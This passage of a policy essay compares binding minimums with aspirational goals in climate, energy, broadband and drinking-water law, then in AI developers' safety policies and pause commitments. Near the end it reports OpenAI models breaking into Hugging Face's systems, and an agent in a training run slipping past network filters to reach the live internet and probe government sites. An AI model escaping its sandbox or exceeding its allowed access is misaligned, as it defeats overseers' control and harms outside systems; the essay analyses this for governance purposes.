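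This is strong evidence that a goal can raise a minimum. The court held that a government owes a document of a certain quality, rejecting the view that it owed only a document with contents of its choice. The minimum rose without governments renegotiating the treaty. They had repeated the goal so often that judges took it seriously, much as some American courts had done with the lawyers' aspirational code.

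A government must make serious efforts to carry out its pledge, and the court can fault it for not trying, but failing to achieve the pledge is not automatically a breach.

The court also found that general international law requires every state to take care not to cause significant harm to the climate. A country that leaves the Paris Agreement therefore still has some obligations, whereas Canada escaped its Kyoto target entirely by leaving that treaty.

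The opinion's practical effect is uncertain. Advisory opinions are not binding, although national courts can rely on them. The test also applies to all the pledges together, and by UNEP's estimates they fail it. But the court gave no formula for dividing the shortfall, so it is hard to show that any particular government has promised too little. Governments submitted more than half of the new pledges after September 2025, when they had had time to read the opinion, and Climate Action Tracker's estimate for those targets did not improve. Many governments had probably finished most of the work on their pledges by then, so the next round will better show whether the opinion affects what they promise.

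### The European Union's 42.5% and 45%

A European Union (EU) law sets both a minimum and a goal for renewable energy. By 2030, renewable sources must supply at least 42.5% of the energy the EU consumes, and member states must "collectively endeavour" to reach 45%.

The European Parliament's *Revision of the Renewable Energy Directive* describes the negotiation that produced the two figures. In July 2021 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed raising the existing minimum from 32% to 40%. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the Commission raised its proposal to 45% to reduce Europe's dependence on Russian fuel. The Council, which represents the national governments, supported only 40%, while the Parliament wanted 45%. On 30 March 2023 they agreed on a binding 42.5%, halfway between their positions, plus an "indicative" 2.5% that brought the total to the Parliament's 45%.

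The aspiration is therefore the part of the Parliament's demand that governments would not accept as a legal requirement. If the Parliament would otherwise have held out for a higher minimum, the aspiration reduced the pressure to raise it. But the two sides might have compromised on the same minimum anyway, in which case the extra 2.5% did not lower the minimum and at least kept the higher figure in the law.

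In 2018, the EU raised its minimum share of renewable energy from 20% for 2020 to 32% for 2030, with a clause that allowed an upward revision by 2023, according to the European Commission. Legislators then raised the 2030 minimum by more than 10 percentage points. The 32% minimum had no official stretch goal alongside it, so a stretch goal can't have caused this increase. A tougher climate target and the war in Ukraine gave governments reasons to raise the minimum, and the revision clause gave them an opportunity.

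The national plans fall short of both figures. Governments' 2023 draft plans would have produced a share of about 39%. The Commission compared them with the binding target and told governments where to do more. By the time it assessed the final plans in May 2025, the total had risen to about 41%, which was 1.5 points below the EU's minimum and four points below its goal. Belgium, Estonia and Poland had not yet submitted their plans. The binding target seems to have influenced the plans, since the Commission used it to criticise them, but there is no sign that governments were planning for 45%.

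Even these plans will be difficult to carry out. The share rose from 22.1% in 2020 to about 25% in 2024, or less than one percentage point a year. To reach 42.5% on time, it would have to rise by almost three points a year.

It is also unclear who would be responsible for a failure. For 2020, every country had its own binding target as well as the common one. The EU as a whole exceeded 20%, but France reached only 19% against a national target of 23%, so it was clear which country had fallen short. For 2030, only the EU-wide target is binding. Each country proposes its own contribution, and if the contributions are too small, the Commission can issue recommendations and propose further measures for the whole EU. It cannot sue an individual country for the missing 1.5 points. It can take a government to court for failing to write the directive into national law, and in July 2025 it began proceedings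 against 26 of the 27 members for missing the deadline for doing so.

Countries do have individual obligations on heating and cooling. Under the 2018 directive, each was to "endeavour" to raise the renewable share in that sector by an indicative 1.3 percentage points a year. The 2023 revision replaced this with a required increase of at least 0.8 points a year on average until 2025 and 1.1 points from 2026 to 2030, plus a further indicative increase for each country. To turn the goal into a minimum that rises on a fixed date, legislators had to set it below the original 1.3 points.

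## Broadband and drinking water: a goal that was abolished and a goal written into law

In August 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) abolished a national goal for internet speeds that it had set 29 months earlier. American drinking-water law also contains ambitious goals that nobody has to reach, but the water regulator cannot simply drop them. The law requires it to set a health goal for every contaminant it regulates and to put the enforceable limit as close to that goal as feasible.

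### What the two broadband speeds were for

Regulators quote broadband speeds in pairs, download first, so a 100/20 connection downloads at 100 megabits per second (Mbps) and uploads at 20. A 100-gigabyte video game takes about nine hours to download at 25 Mbps, a little over two hours at 100 Mbps and less than 15 minutes at 1,000 Mbps.

Section 706 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996 requires the FCC to determine every year whether "advanced telecommunications capability" is reaching all Americans in a reasonable and timely fashion. The Act doesn't specify a speed, so the FCC chooses a benchmark. The FCC's *2024 Section 706 Report* raised it from 25/3 Mbps (download/upload), where it had been since 2015, to 100/20 Mbps. About 7% of Americans could not get a fixed connection that fast without using a satellite. The share was 28% in rural areas and 23% on tribal lands. The FCC concluded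 that deployment was too slow.

The benchmark measures national progress and does not bind internet providers, so a company that sells only 50/5 connections has not breached anything. After a negative finding, the FCC must "take immediate action" by removing barriers to investment and promoting competition. The benchmark can still affect providers indirectly. Minnesota and West Virginia had tied the speed in at least one of their own programmes to it, and the law firm Cooley, in *FCC Adopts New Minimum Standards for Broadband Services* (2024), expected it to influence how other federal and state agencies designed their programmes.

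In the same report, the FCC set a long-term goal of 1,000/500, or one gigabit per second for downloads. It called the goal aspirational and did not intend to use it for the annual finding. The FCC meant the goal to give the industry something to strive for, guide its own efforts, and discourage states from settling for old standards. Georgia and Oregon, for example, still had programmes that accepted 25/3.

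The FCC set no deadline for the goal. It wanted to watch the market before choosing a date, because many providers had promised to build gigabit networks within 10 years in return for subsidies and were still years from finishing. Fewer than half of households could get 1,000/500 at the time. The FCC also reserved the right to change the goal if deployment sped up or slowed down.

No rule connected the two speeds. The FCC raised the benchmark because of the speeds that people were already buying and using, providers were selling, and subsidy programmes required. More than 90% of Americans had been able to get download speeds of 100 Mbps since 2018, six years before the benchmark reached that speed. INCOMPAS, a trade association, wanted the benchmark itself set at one gigabit, arguing that a speed many providers had already surpassed was hardly "advanced". The FCC thought quadrupling the download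 speed was enough for the time being, especially as Congress had just used 100/20 in a $42 billion construction programme.

Gigabit speed was only an aspiration for the country, but it was a condition of payment for some subsidised providers. The FCC's Rural Digital Opportunity Fund, which pays companies to serve rural areas, has a performance tier of 1,000/500 Mbps. More than 85% of the fund's winners have committed to gigabit service, according to *Statement of Commissioner Anna Gomez* (Gomez, 2026).

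### Fears of a hidden obligation

Several trade groups objected to the long-term goal, arguing that nobody could predict what customers would need. ACA Connects, which represents smaller cable companies, feared it would distort investment. The FCC replied that the goal was "merely" aspirational and should not disturb any sensible investment plan. But elsewhere in the report, the FCC predicted that the goal would encourage companies to build faster networks. The two statements are hard to reconcile, since encouraging companies to build faster networks means changing their investment plans.

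TechFreedom, a think tank that favours light regulation, objected to raising the benchmark. In *FCC's 706 Report Aims at Sweeping New Broadband Regulations*, it treated the exercise as a route to new rules and compared promising the higher speed to promising everyone a Ferrari when a Honda Civic would get them to the same places. It also warned that limited public money would go toward giving some people more speed than they need, leaving less help for people who are harder to serve.

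The fear that an official number will acquire legal force is reasonable. In the Minnesota and West Virginia programmes, one agency set a number for its own assessment and another made it a condition of funding. The FCC invited this when it said that the goal should send a signal to other policymakers. But a state that pays for a faster network has chosen to do so, and can be open about the cost. The concern is stronger when a standard introduced as voluntary acquires force without anyone deciding that it should, as happened to the aspirations in the American lawyers' code.

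### Why the FCC abolished the goal

Brendan Carr, who had dissented from the 2024 report, later became the FCC's chairman. In July 2025 his agency circulated a draft, *Inquiry Concerning Deployment of Advanced Telecommunications Capability to All Americans* (2025), which proposed to "abolish without replacement" the long-term goal. The FCC issued its final decision on 14 August 2026.

The main legal argument was that section 706 does not mention a long-term goal. The draft cited *Loper Bright*, a 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court held that an agency may not rely on a merely plausible reading of a statute if a better one exists. Carr's FCC read section 706 as covering only the availability of broadband. It therefore also dropped affordability and the other criteria that the 2024 report had added.

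The FCC also argued in the draft that a gigabit goal might breach its duty to treat technologies neutrally. It said the goal "may be unreasonably prejudicial" to satellite and fixed wireless services, which could not reach that speed. Fixed wireless connects a building by radio instead of a cable. Both services can serve remote places where laying fibre is expensive, so a goal that steered public money towards fibre might leave some households waiting for a connection that satellite or fixed wireless could have provided sooner.

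The FCC denied in its final report, as quoted in Slashdot's *FCC Abolishes Gigabit Speed Goal, Suggesting It Is Unfair To Slower Technologies*, that its concern about neutrality merely accommodated slower services. It said it could not predict future technology or what customers would want, and that the goal served no positive purpose. In the draft, the FCC had made a related point, which is difficult to answer, that even the people who set the goal had been too unsure about the future to give it a date.

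The statutory argument better explains why the FCC could drop the long-term goal than why it had to. Section 706 mentions neither the gigabit goal nor the 100/20 benchmark. The FCC needs a benchmark to answer the question Congress asked but does not need a long-term goal, so treating the two differently makes sense. But the same draft proposed keeping a short-term goal for schools of one gigabit per 1,000 students and staff. If the FCC could choose that number itself, the lack of a gigabit goal for homes in the statute was not a decisive reason to abolish one.

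The two sides disagree about what neutrality means. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat on the commission, argued that it means judging every technology by the same standard and supporting those that perform best. The FCC had taken that position in 2024, when it wrote that a technology either provides the required capability or doesn't. Carr's FCC focused instead on how a standard affects competition between technologies. But any speed standard affects that competition, including the 100/20 benchmark that the FCC kept, so neutrality alone cannot show that a gigabit is too high. Critics of the gigabit goal would also have to show that people don't need that speed, or that the money would do more good elsewhere.

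POTs and PANs' *The 2026 FCC Broadband Report* (2026), a post on an industry blog, describes the goal as anathema to satellite, cellular and fixed wireless companies, while cable companies were on course to largely meet it. The cable industry's associations still supported abolishing it, according to a report on longform.social. They may have worried less about missing the goal than about how regulators might later use it.

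### A new pass mark

In the decision that abolished the goal, the FCC also found that broadband deployment was now reasonable and timely. According to the FCC (2026), 96.9% of Americans could get 100/20 from a fixed service on the ground, and the number who could not had fallen by about 43% in two years. That still left roughly 10 million people without such a service.

The FCC had also changed how it judged the figures. In 2024 it asked whether everyone already had access, but in 2026 it asked whether access was spreading at a reasonable pace, which it considered closer to the statute's phrase "is being deployed". The benchmark stayed at 100/20, but the country could now pass with millions of people below it. A promiser that also decides what counts as success can make a standard easier to meet without changing its number.

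With satellites included, the report put 100/20 coverage at 99.7% of the population. Gomez called this figure misleading because fewer than half of satellite customers got those speeds in 2025. Trees and buildings can block the signal, and the service slows when many people in one area use it.

Nobody has shown that abolishing the goal slowed the construction of any network, and it is too soon to tell. Providers that took the rural fund's money for gigabit service still have to deliver it, because their obligation comes from the fund's rules rather than the goal.

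### Britain's 10 megabits and its gigabit

The United Kingdom has a legal minimum for broadband. Since March 2020, people without a decent connection have had the right to request one with a download speed of at least 10 Mbps and an upload speed of at least 1 Mbps. BT must provide it across most of the country, and KCOM in the Hull area. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can enforce the obligation.

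The right is enforceable, but it has limits. It does not apply if the home can already get a decent connection at an affordable price, or is due to get one from a publicly funded scheme within a year. Parliament also capped what the provider has to spend on each home. If a connection costs more than £3,400, the customer has to pay the excess, which can be very large for an isolated farmhouse.

The government's ambition is far higher and has changed repeatedly. In 2019 Boris Johnson promised gigabit-capable broadband for every home and business by 2025. In November 2020 his government reduced this to at least 85% of premises by 2025, and in 2022 it added a target of at least 99% by 2030. In June 2025 a Labour government moved the 99% target to 2032. None of these revisions required a change in the law.

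The reduced target of 85% by 2025 seems to have been realistic. Ofcom put gigabit coverage at 83% in July 2024 and 87% a year later. Judged only by the reduced target, this was a success, but more than a tenth of the country still lacked the coverage originally promised.

Over the same period, the legal minimum stayed at 10 Mbit/s for downloads and 1 Mbit/s for uploads. By the end of 2025, the government was aiming for a download speed 100 times what a household could legally demand. Households that gigabit networks had not reached were still entitled only to that minimum.

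The law does contain a weak mechanism for raising the legal minimum. Once at least 75% of premises subscribe to connections of 30 Mbps or more, the government must ask Ofcom to review whether the minimum should be higher. The trigger depends on what most customers buy, not on the gigabit ambition. After the review, ministers decide whether to raise the minimum, and they need not do so.

### How the drinking-water law ties a limit to a goal

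The US Safe Drinking Water Act of 1974, which Congress strengthened in 1986 and 1996, requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set two numbers for most of the contaminants it regulates. The first, the *maximum contaminant level goal*, is the level at which no known or expected harm to health occurs, with an adequate margin of safety. The EPA may not consider cost when it sets this goal. For substances that cause cancer and have no known safe dose, the goal is normally zero.

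The *maximum contaminant level* is the limit that water suppliers must meet. A supplier that exceeds it must tell its customers. State or federal regulators can order the supplier to treat the water and can seek penalties, and citizens can sue. Neither regulators nor citizens can take action under the Act against a supplier merely for missing the goal. Suppliers must print the goal beside the limit in their yearly water-quality reports to customers.

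The Act links the numbers in a fixed order:

1. The EPA sets the goal from the evidence about health.
2. It identifies the feasible level closest to the goal, which is what the best available technology can achieve under field conditions, taking cost into account.
3. It normally adopts that level as the limit. If the benefits would not justify the costs, it may choose a less strict limit that gives the greatest reduction in health risk at a justified cost.
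4. It reviews each standard at least every six years, and any revision must maintain or improve the protection of health.

The last step is a ratchet on an enforceable minimum, whereas the Paris Agreement's ratchet applies to pledges that governments need not achieve. The arrangement also avoids the problem with the Clean Air Act of 1970, which made a seemingly impossible goal the binding standard. The goal for a contaminant in drinking water can be zero because the enforceable limit may be set at the level that treatment can practically reach.

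### Arsenic: from 50 to 10

Arsenic occurs naturally in rock and groundwater, and long exposure can cause cancers of the bladder, lung and skin. The American limit for arsenic in drinking water, 50 micrograms per litre, dated from 1942. In 1986 Congress told the EPA to revise it within three years. The agency missed that deadline, and in 1996 Congress set a new one.

In January 2001 the EPA finally set a goal of zero and a limit of 10. It had found that large water systems could feasibly get down to 3, and had proposed 5 the year before. It chose 10 because of its estimates of costs and benefits, given here in millions of dollars a year:

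| Possible limit (micrograms per litre) | Cost | Benefits the EPA could value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 698 | 214–491 |
| 5 | 415 | 191–356 |
| 10 | 180 | 140–198 |
| 20 | 67 | 66–75 |

Lowering the limit from 10 to 3 would have cost an extra $518 million a year and added between $74 million and $293 million in benefits. The EPA could not put a value on every illness that arsenic may cause, so the true benefits were probably higher. The cost per household also varied widely with the size of the water system. At a limit of 10, a household served by one of the smallest affected systems could expect to pay more than $300 a year, while one in a very large city would pay less than a dollar.

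The new Bush administration suspended the rule within weeks and ordered further reviews. A National Academy of Sciences panel found that the cancer risk was greater than the EPA had estimated. In October 2001 the administration kept the limit of 10, and suppliers had until January 2006 to comply.

The EPA set the goal of zero and the new limit in the same decision, after the old limit of 50 had stayed unchanged for half a century, so the goal did not gradually lower the limit. The limit changed because a law required the EPA to act by a certain date and to explain any limit above the feasible level. The duty to move towards the goal had not been enough without a deadline.

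The six-year reviews since then have left the limit at 10, although New Jersey and New Hampshire have adopted limits of 5 for their own suppliers. The rule against weakening limits has prevented the federal government from going back to 50, but the EPA can weigh costs against benefits, so it can keep the limit at 10 for as long as it considers a stricter one too expensive.

### PFOA and PFOS: a limit set by what laboratories can measure

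PFOA and PFOS are industrial chemicals in the group called PFAS, or "forever chemicals", which break down extremely slowly. Manufacturers used them in products such as non-stick pans and firefighting foam. In 2016 the EPA advised that drinking water should contain no more than 70 nanograms per litre of the two combined, but suppliers did not have to follow the advice.

In April 2024 the agency set a goal of zero for each chemical and a binding limit of 4 nanograms per litre. A nanogram is a thousandth of a microgram, so the limit is 1/2,500 of the one for arsenic. The EPA chose 4 because laboratories across the country could not reliably measure smaller amounts. Treatment might remove more, but a regulator cannot enforce a limit if ordinary tests cannot detect violations. Better instruments could therefore make a stricter limit feasible even if water treatment stayed the same.

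The EPA estimated that the whole rule, which also covered several other PFAS, would cost about $1.5 billion a year and bring benefits worth about the same. Water suppliers thought the cost would be much higher and challenged the rule in court. They had until 2029 to comply.

In May 2025, under the Trump administration, the EPA said it would keep the limits for PFOA and PFOS but planned to give suppliers until 2031 to comply. It also planned to rescind the limits on the other PFAS in the rule. That September it asked a federal court to strike those limits down, arguing that the previous administration had skipped a required step in making them. Environmental groups saw this as a way around the ban on weakening standards, because the EPA wouldn't have to revise a limit that a court had declared invalid.

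The PFAS dispute shows that a minimum can be loosened despite a ratchet, either by postponing the date it takes effect or by arguing that it was never lawfully adopted. Both take more effort than the FCC needed to abolish its goal, because the EPA has to give public reasons and opponents can ask a court to decide whether those reasons satisfy the Act.

Drinking-water goals can also become obligations under the Superfund law on contaminated land, which requires some clean-ups to meet the health goals where these are "relevant and appropriate". The EPA applies this only to goals above zero and uses the enforceable limit where the goal is zero. The broadband companies' fear of hidden obligations has a precedent here, but Congress created this obligation openly in a statute, and the EPA restricted it to goals that a clean-up could meet.

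### Who could delete an AI company's goals

None of the AI commitments examined earlier requires a company to move its minimum towards its goal. Anthropic's promise not to weaken its ASL-3 protections resembles the water law's ban on weakening standards, but Anthropic's board can amend the policy that contains it.

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's capability thresholds raise the requirements only when models become more dangerous. A company whose models stayed below the next threshold would not have to adopt a better defence even if one became affordable.

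The companies can also delete their goals as freely as the FCC deleted its own. They would face criticism but would not need an outsider's consent.

The company in the stolen-weights example could borrow the water law's method. Every year, an outside examiner would identify the strongest defences a company of its size could run in practice. The company would have to adopt them within a fixed time or publish its reasons for thinking the cost outweighed the benefit. It could replace a defence only with one that protected the weights at least as well. The goal of stopping every state from stealing the weights could stay out of reach, as zero arsenic does, and still affect what the company had to do.

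This would be harder for AI than for water. Arsenic is measured in micrograms per litre, and the EPA can learn what is feasible from thousands of water systems. Only a few companies protect the most valuable model weights, and they keep many of the details secret. The examiner would have to judge whether one set of defences was as good as another without a comparable unit. Six years between reviews would also be far too long.

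Cost would be as contentious as it was for arsenic. A developer could argue that a defence would slow its researchers too much, and the value of preventing a theft that has never happened is much less certain than the value of preventing a known number of cancers. It is therefore important that the developer does not decide alone what is feasible. The developer would also have to give someone else, such as an independent trust, a veto over repealing the rule, because otherwise it could abolish the rule as easily as it can now abolish a goal.

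## Whether a voluntary minimum survives competition

A developer that adopted such a rule would pay for safeguards its rivals could skip. Anthropic cited a version of this problem as its reason for dropping its best-known minimum requirement, the promise to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Later that year, OpenAI paused training twice while its rivals carried on.

### The promise of 2023

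In its first policy, Anthropic said it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. It expected these to be "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two.

Under the policy, Anthropic would test a model each time its effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grew fourfold. The tests were meant to give a warning while the model was still about a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the dangerous level, so that it could not become dangerous between two tests. If a test gave a warning and the next level of security was not ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. After a false alarm, it could write new tests, update the policy and continue. If the danger was real, training would stay paused until the company had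 defined the next safety level and built the security for it. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It would measure the risk from its models as if no other company had advanced AI, because a rival's model posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The only exception was for an "extreme emergency", and Anthropic would use it only in consultation with governments, making its case in public as far as possible.

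### How the escape clause grew

The second version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), was still, in its own words, a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But it also added the wider escape clause that GovAI describes, which applies when a rival is about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection.

The clause was in a footnote. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, says there that the company might lower its requirements in that situation because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". This is close to the argument that the company had ruled out in 2023. Anthropic left the wider clause out of its list of the second version's most notable changes.

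METR's original 2023 outline for such policies also let a developer keep scaling if its rivals were careless, but on stricter terms. The developer would first have to exhaust other ways of preventing the danger, including intensive lobbying for regulation, and then tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. In its footnote, Anthropic also promised to lobby the US government, but it did not require that effort to fail before it lowered its safeguards.

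The 2025 version still included a promise to pause. If Anthropic lacked the security a model needed, it would not train equally or more capable models until it had that security. It could keep the first model under interim protection, such as storing its weights on an isolated network, but would delete the weights if no interim measure was adequate. The promise to arrange the company's finances for a pause had become a promise to run exercises and "set expectations with internal stakeholders".

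### What Anthropic removed

The February 2026 rewrite removed both the promise to pause and the escape clause, which Anthropic had never used. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), concedes that the situation it fears, where a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for. In April, Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where none of its remaining promises required it, though outsiders could hardly show that it had failed to consider it. Anthropic described that revision as mostly clarification.

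People still disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, describes the old promise to pause as implied. GovAI notes that others think it was stronger than Anthropic's defenders now suggest. GovAI thinks the escape clause made all the old commitments conditional in principle, but that Anthropic gave the impression that the pause was binding and failed to correct that impression.

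Each side can find support in some version of the text. "Implied" describes the 2023 policy poorly, since that policy used the word "commit" and had only a narrow exception. It fits the later versions somewhat better, because under those a single careless rival could have released Anthropic from its requirements. In every version, the company's board could change the policy after consulting the Trust, so nobody outside Anthropic could have held it to the promise.

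### A game with two developers

The collective action argument can be modeled as a game in which two developers each decide whether to keep or relax a costly safeguard. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for a developer, counting both money and influence, with Developer A's number listed first.

| | B holds | B relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A relaxes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

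If B holds, A gets 3 by holding and 4 by relaxing. If B relaxes, A gets 0 by holding and 1 by relaxing. A therefore gains a point by relaxing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both relax and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Talking it over does not solve the problem, because each developer would still gain by breaking an agreement to hold.

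A penalty of 2 for relaxing would make holding the better choice whatever the rival does. Relaxing would then be worth 2 if the rival holds and −1 if the rival relaxes, while holding would still be worth 3 and 0. Any penalty above 1 would be enough if it were certain. If an inspector catches only 40% of the developers that relax, the average penalty for relaxing falls to 0.8, and relaxing is again the better choice.

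The penalty also has to apply to both developers. If only A faces it, A holds, B relaxes, and A gets 0, which is worse than the 1 it would have had with no penalty. A public promise to pause works like this one-sided penalty, because breaking it embarrasses only the company that made it. This is the best argument for Anthropic's decision. The stronger the embarrassment Karnofsky relies on, the worse the position of a company that has promised more than its rivals.

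Developers can sometimes keep to a minimum without a penalty by matching each other. If A will do whatever B does, and B knows it, B has to choose between both holding (3) and both relaxing (1), so it holds. In practice A needs time to notice that B has relaxed. Suppose the game has many rounds, and A holds until it sees B relax, then relaxes for good. B gains one point in the round before A notices and loses two in every round after that.

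If *p* is the chance that each round is followed by another, holding throughout is worth 3/(1 − *p*) to B on average, and relaxing is worth 4 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Holding is better when *p* is more than about 33%. If A needs two rounds to notice, that threshold rises to about 58%.

Matching therefore works when developers can see each other's safeguards, react quickly and expect the competition to continue. AI developers keep many of their safeguards secret and never release some of their strongest models. They may also think that whoever automates AI research first will pull so far ahead that later competition hardly matters, in which case the threat of retaliation would deter them much less.

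### Whether the rivals want the same thing

Karnofsky does not see the race as a coordination problem, although the policy he led gives a collective action problem as its reason. He thinks the prisoner's dilemma is a poor model of today's industry because some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning.

That alone does not set the industry apart from the game, where B also does best when A holds and B relaxes. The outcome depends on whether the rival prefers everyone holding to everyone relaxing. Suppose that B is catching up and thinks the dangers are exaggerated, so it values the outcome where both relax at 3 and the one where both hold at only 2. A's offer to match B then gives B no reason to hold, because B prefers the outcome that A threatens. The penalty would have to be more than 3 to make B hold whatever A does.

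Both accounts advise against promising to pause alone, but they suggest different remedies. Better ways of checking on each other might be enough if the leading developers all want to slow down, but only outside pressure will stop a developer that doesn't.

GovAI and Karnofsky also disagree about what a lone pause would achieve. GovAI thinks that pausing would have credibly signaled that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have prompted action on the collective problem. Karnofsky argues that a company in a strong position is more persuasive when it calls for everyone to stop, just as a chess player who is winning can more credibly offer a draw. He accepts that pausing alone could be right in some circumstances, but does not trust himself to define them in advance.

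### Anthropic's three promises about its rivals

Anthropic replaced the old promise with three promises that depend on what other developers do. They appear in an appendix to the policy, and only two can delay a model.

- **When Anthropic is ahead.** If it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
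- **When all its close competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their protection, and will delay its own models until it does.
- **When a competitor has a better safeguard.** Anthropic will try to match it if the cost is similar, but will not necessarily delay anything.

"Highly capable" means Anthropic has concluded that a model crosses its automated-research threshold. A model that could help someone make a known biological weapon, but could not automate research, would not trigger either promise to delay.

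The promises also leave out what may be the most common situation:

| Competitors' models | Competitors' safeguards | Does Anthropic promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly well behind | Any | Yes, while the lead lasts |
| Close or ahead | All strong | Yes, until it matches them |
| Close or ahead | Weak at one or more companies | No |
| Anthropic cannot tell | Anthropic cannot tell | No |

The second promise applies only if all the close competitors are careful, so one careless company is enough to cancel it. Anthropic gave this situation as its reason for the rewrite, which keeps parts of the old escape clause as reporting duties. If Anthropic thinks the industry's overall risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to its rivals, its Risk Report has to compare their safeguards with Anthropic's and describe what the company did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

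The last row may matter even more, because Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies. When Anthropic was uncertain about a rival, the old policy kept its safeguards in place, whereas the new one leaves it free to continue. If two developers adopted the new rule, each might wait for proof that the other was holding, so neither would hold even though both would prefer to.

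Karnofsky expects these promises to do little good or harm and regards them as signals of intent. He opposed a stricter rule under which Anthropic would pause unless it had evidence that its competitors were careful, because it could force the company into an expensive pause that nobody thought useful. But he thinks the promises could become a significant forcing function if every leading company made them and shared evidence of its safeguards.

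### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has had its own escape clause since April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

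This is closer to Anthropic's old clause than to its new promises, because the safeguards stay in place unless OpenAI acts to lower them. The last condition is stricter than anything in Anthropic's footnote. If two companies both followed it, neither could undercut the other, and their safeguards would fall no further than the level of whichever company was weaker at the start. A third company without such a rule could still lead both to lower their safeguards to just above its own level. OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met the conditions.

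### What OpenAI stopped in August and September

On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had temporarily slowed down. After some of its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI had stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research systems, then let the work resume piece by piece as it met new security rules. It had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was much of the work on Astra. OpenAI wrote that the new security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

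OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, did not join in. Four days earlier, Anthropic had concluded that its most capable models did not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to go public at the time.

The September pause was broader but shorter. On 20 September, an AI agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the pause was to last until the company had confirmed the repair and attacked its own defences again. In its November account, OpenAI said the pause lasted 11 days, from 20 September to 1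 October. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that the company had expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

### Whether OpenAI had to stop

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the August pause by saying that the company had "always said we would take action" if capabilities outpaced safety, but such a general statement does not specify when to stop or for how long.

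The Preparedness Framework was more specific. The 2025 version required safeguards during the development of a model at the Critical level, and required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified those safeguards. On 7 August the company decided that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity, and on 1 September it confirmed it. The framework was therefore a strong reason to hold back Astra. It less clearly required the two-week pause, which covered the latest models intended for release, or the restrictions that followed the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra. OpenAI described the slowdown as time it wanted to meet its own standards, and said that its new approach went beyond the framework.

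In September, OpenAI explained its decision to pause by citing its safety case, which had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. When the assumption failed, the argument for continuing failed too. A safety case is supposed to work this way, but OpenAI had not yet made one a formal condition of training. It did not call for such documentation to be compulsory until 28 September, during the pause. An existing minimum may have required part of what OpenAI did, and the company did the rest on its own judgement.

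### What the pauses say about the game

In the game, a developer that holds alone gets 0 and should relax. OpenAI held alone twice, so its payoffs were evidently different. One reason is that weak safeguards had already hurt the company. Its models had compromised parts of its own research systems and Hugging Face's, and the incidents alarmed the public. Several of OpenAI's senior safety staff had also recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that even more of its researchers would have left without a pause.

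If a company loses staff and reputation by relaxing its minimum, it already faces something like the penalty in the game. The same reasoning supports Anthropic's abandoned promise to arrange its finances for a pause. A company that can afford to stop loses less by holding alone, and if its payoff from doing so is above 1, it should hold even when its rival relaxes.

But these pauses were minor compared with the one Anthropic had feared. OpenAI stopped some of its work for 11 days to two weeks, and part of it for longer, to fix faults that its engineers could find. Karnofsky thought that protecting model weights from states might require a pause of years. The faults had also caused visible incidents, and a developer has much less reason to hold back over a danger that has not yet hurt anyone or that would mainly affect people outside the company. The pauses are good evidence that competition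 does not rule out every precaution that slows a company down, but they are only weak evidence that a company would keep a minimum while losing ground for a long time.

Freedman expects how long such efforts last to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for companies to verify alignment. OpenAI now doubts that companies can rely on restraint alone. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action among developers, combined with government measures that change their incentives and help with monitoring. The American president gave little reason to expect such measures in September, when he told reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

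OpenAI has since proposed shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It described its own pause as a competitive disadvantage. As a step towards a common yardstick, it decided to publish how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, had changed over time. That would help developers compare their models' capabilities, but to match each other's safeguards, they would still need a way to see them.

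## Whether law can supply the minimum

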